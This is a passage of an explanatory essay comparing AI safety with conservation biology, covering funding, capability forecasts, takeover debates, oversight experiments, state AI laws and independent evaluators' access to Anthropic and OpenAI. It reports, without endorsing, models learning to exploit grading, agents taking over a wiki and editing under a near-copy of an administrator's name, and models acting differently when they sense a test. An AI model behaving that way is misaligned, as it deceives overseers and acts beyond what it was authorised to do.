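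Many newcomers to AI safety train through programs such as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which pairs them with mentors. Its applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Universities struggle to compete, partly because building one leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips. The field also moves too fast for a six-year doctorate.

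Working outside universities saves time, but it removes the check of peer review. METR and Cotra both published their November findings on their own websites. Readers could criticize the findings at once, but no editor required METR or Cotra to answer criticism before publishing. Peer review at *Conservation Biology* was also weak at first, because the reviewers were mostly the founders and their students, but it improved as the field spread.

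Both fields have depended on a few donors. For years the largest charitable funder of AI safety was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder. AI safety lost another big donor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and conservation projects later lost USAID funding. Donors also influence which questions get studied. According to the same forum post, more people began studying whether AI systems can be sentient after Longview, which advises donors, funded that work. In conservation, elephants likewise received funding before beetles.

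### Public appeals and forecasts

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it, whereas in the spotted owl dispute the timber companies fought the biologists. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes researchers calling for a slowdown after several incidents with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. That September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called on the industry to slow down.

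A warning from someone who profits from the technology may be more convincing because it seems to go against that person's interests, but it may also sound like an advertisement for how powerful the product is. The experiments on trust in scientists don't show which effect is larger, because the scientists in them had nothing to sell. Amodei can also begin with his own company, an option Noss didn't have when he called for protecting half of nature.

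Forecasts in AI safety are at least as dramatic as those of Norman Myers. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, wrote in November that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Superintelligence usually means AI that is better than people at nearly everything. Kasirzadeh thinks talk of extinction can make practical lawmakers wary because it sounds like science fiction.

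Unlike Myers, AI forecasters can soon check their predictions about capability. In January 2026, the best model Cotra knew of could complete software tasks that take a human expert five hours about half the time. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, or $\log_2(24/5) \approx 2.3$ doublings. The next version, released two and a half months after the five-hour model, scored about 12 hours, which is 1.3 doublings and more than half of the growth she had expected by December. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative. The measurement was rough, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, she publicly acknowledged her mistake within two months, while people repeated Myers's figure for twenty years. Her error, unlike Lovejoy's, was an underestimate.

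### Takeover or normal technology

Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to score. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, spoke in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. In an interview he said that a takeover might come within 6 to 12 months (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). He wants developers to pause until security is much better and they are much better at making AI do what people intend.

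The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took nearly the opposite view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to cover technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They see AI as a tool people can and should keep under control, and they expect its largest effects to take decades because organizations are slow to change how they work. They want to prepare society to withstand many kinds of failure, and they distrust drastic measures aimed at a hypothetical superintelligence.

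Kasirzadeh makes a similar argument without using their label. Aviation became safe through decades of learning from failures, and she wants AI companies to report near misses confidentially, as airlines do. She considers human extinction a legitimate research topic, but not the only or most urgent reason for AI policy.

The two sides disagree about speed and recovery. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before supports Christiano on how quickly capabilities grow. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the delay to come in putting those capabilities to use. The disagreement about recovery resembles the one between Soulé, who stressed thresholds, and Kareiva, who stressed how often nature bounces back. Engineers can learn from a plane crash because other planes are still flying, but if Christiano is right, an AI takeover would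 leave nobody in a position to apply the lesson.

Three quiet years would not settle the matter either. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that one view puts the chance of a takeover in that time at 40% and the other at 1%, and that someone considers the two views equally likely. If no takeover happens, the probability of the first view falls only to

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.99} \approx 38\%.$$

Ecologists who explained missing extinctions as a debt had a similar problem, since their forecast could survive a long run of contrary evidence.

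### Evidence, experiments and law

Biologists can calculate an extinction rate from the about 900 extinctions recorded since 1500. There is no comparable rate for AI takeovers because none has happened, but there is a record of smaller incidents. Moody describes one in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board for solving tasks, and made some edits under a name almost identical to an administrator's. The incident shows that AI systems do things nobody authorized. That is one step in the argument that AI could take over, but the incident provides little evidence for the several other steps. The speaker in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* has met people who almost hope for a disaster because they think it would convince the public, but doubts that it would, given how the world has responded to climate disasters.

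AI researchers can run experiments more easily than conservation biologists can. Biologists had to shoot barred owls to learn how the birds were affecting spotted owls, whereas an AI laboratory can copy a model, change one thing and compare the two versions. AI researchers can also study problems before they arise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a method called sandwiching, for studying how people might supervise AI that knows more than they do. The experimenters choose a subject in which the model is better than the supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good work out of the model, and the expert then judges whether the supervisor succeeded.

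The results may not carry over to a later, more capable model that no expert can judge. Models can also behave differently when a situation looks like a test, whereas an owl that answers a recorded call doesn't adjust its behaviour to suit the survey. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI that demonstrated this in models.

Owl biologists had the Endangered Species Act. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI, though some states have begun to legislate. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires published frameworks, but it requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according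 to the trade publication The Paypers (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

These duties mainly require disclosure. When biologists found that a timber sale would jeopardize the owl, the law barred the sale unless the God Squad exempted it. None of the duties above lets an evaluator's finding block the release of a model in that way.

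### Who may look inside the companies

Without such a law, outsiders need the companies' permission. In September 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to let independent evaluators in, and both companies had begun doing so by mid-November.

Anthropic's terms are more generous. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Six METR employees now have equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

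METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what this kind of access can produce. Over eleven weeks, METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

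Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and it would also be a good safety reason to redact the evidence, but readers can't check either that claim or the central conclusion. Donors never released the Ford Foundation's studies of conservation charities, whereas METR could at least publish its conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing.

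METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR noted that it might lose access in future if it criticized redactions. So far there is little sign of this. In May METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey, and a few months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access. But a company that is open this year could later restrict access, and no law would stop it.

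OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Transluce, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce has six weeks, and OpenAI approves its staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction matters because it would prevent a group from publishing a finding like that of Mowshowitz (2026), who reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

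Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They may not publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless the company formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety research group, complained to NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

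### What transfers, and on what condition

Soulé's practice of listing values separately from factual assumptions would suit AI safety, as long as the field keeps the two lists separate. The Society for Conservation Biology's 2005 plan mixed them.

AI safety can also use conditional findings, which state what a given aim requires, if someone other than the developer chooses the aim. Biologists could tell a judge what a viable owl population needed because federal rules already required one. Anthropic wrote its own factor-of-two threshold and was the first to judge whether it had crossed that threshold. A legislature or regulator could set such thresholds instead, and evaluators could report results for several of them, as Wilhere recommended for extinction risk.

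Registered reports may work better in AI safety than in ecology because much of the research consists of planned experiments. The evaluator and the company would agree on the questions before anyone saw results. The company would also have to give up the right to cancel a study halfway.

The Thomas committee's openness to outsiders is harder to copy, because an evaluator can't publish details that would help people build dangerous systems. A second team, independent of the company and the first team, could read the full evidence and say publicly whether it supports the first team's conclusion. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee, which is a start, but that committee belongs to OpenAI's foundation. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give the evidence to people the company didn't choose.

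Researchers can publicly score any forecast that gives a date and something to measure. This works for forecasts of how long a software task AI can complete, but hardly at all for forecasts of an AI takeover.

The legal strategy that saved old forest does not currently transfer to AI safety. Judges Zilly and Dwyer could hold officials to the evidence because statutes specified what those officials had to protect. AI safety also cannot rely on corrections as slow as those in conservation biology. Geneticists have argued about the figures 50 and 500 for more than forty years, and managers could use the old numbers in the meantime because inbreeding acts over generations. AI companies replace their models within months, so a correction that takes two years may describe systems that nobody uses anymore.

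Soulé's advice to act before all the facts are known is also less helpful in AI safety, because people disagree about which action to take. In New Guinea, everyone involved knew that acting early meant drawing park boundaries. In AI, Christiano thinks it means a pause, Narayanan and Kapoor would make institutions more resilient, and Anthropic has asked the industry to slow down, although its own models are improving twice as fast as before.
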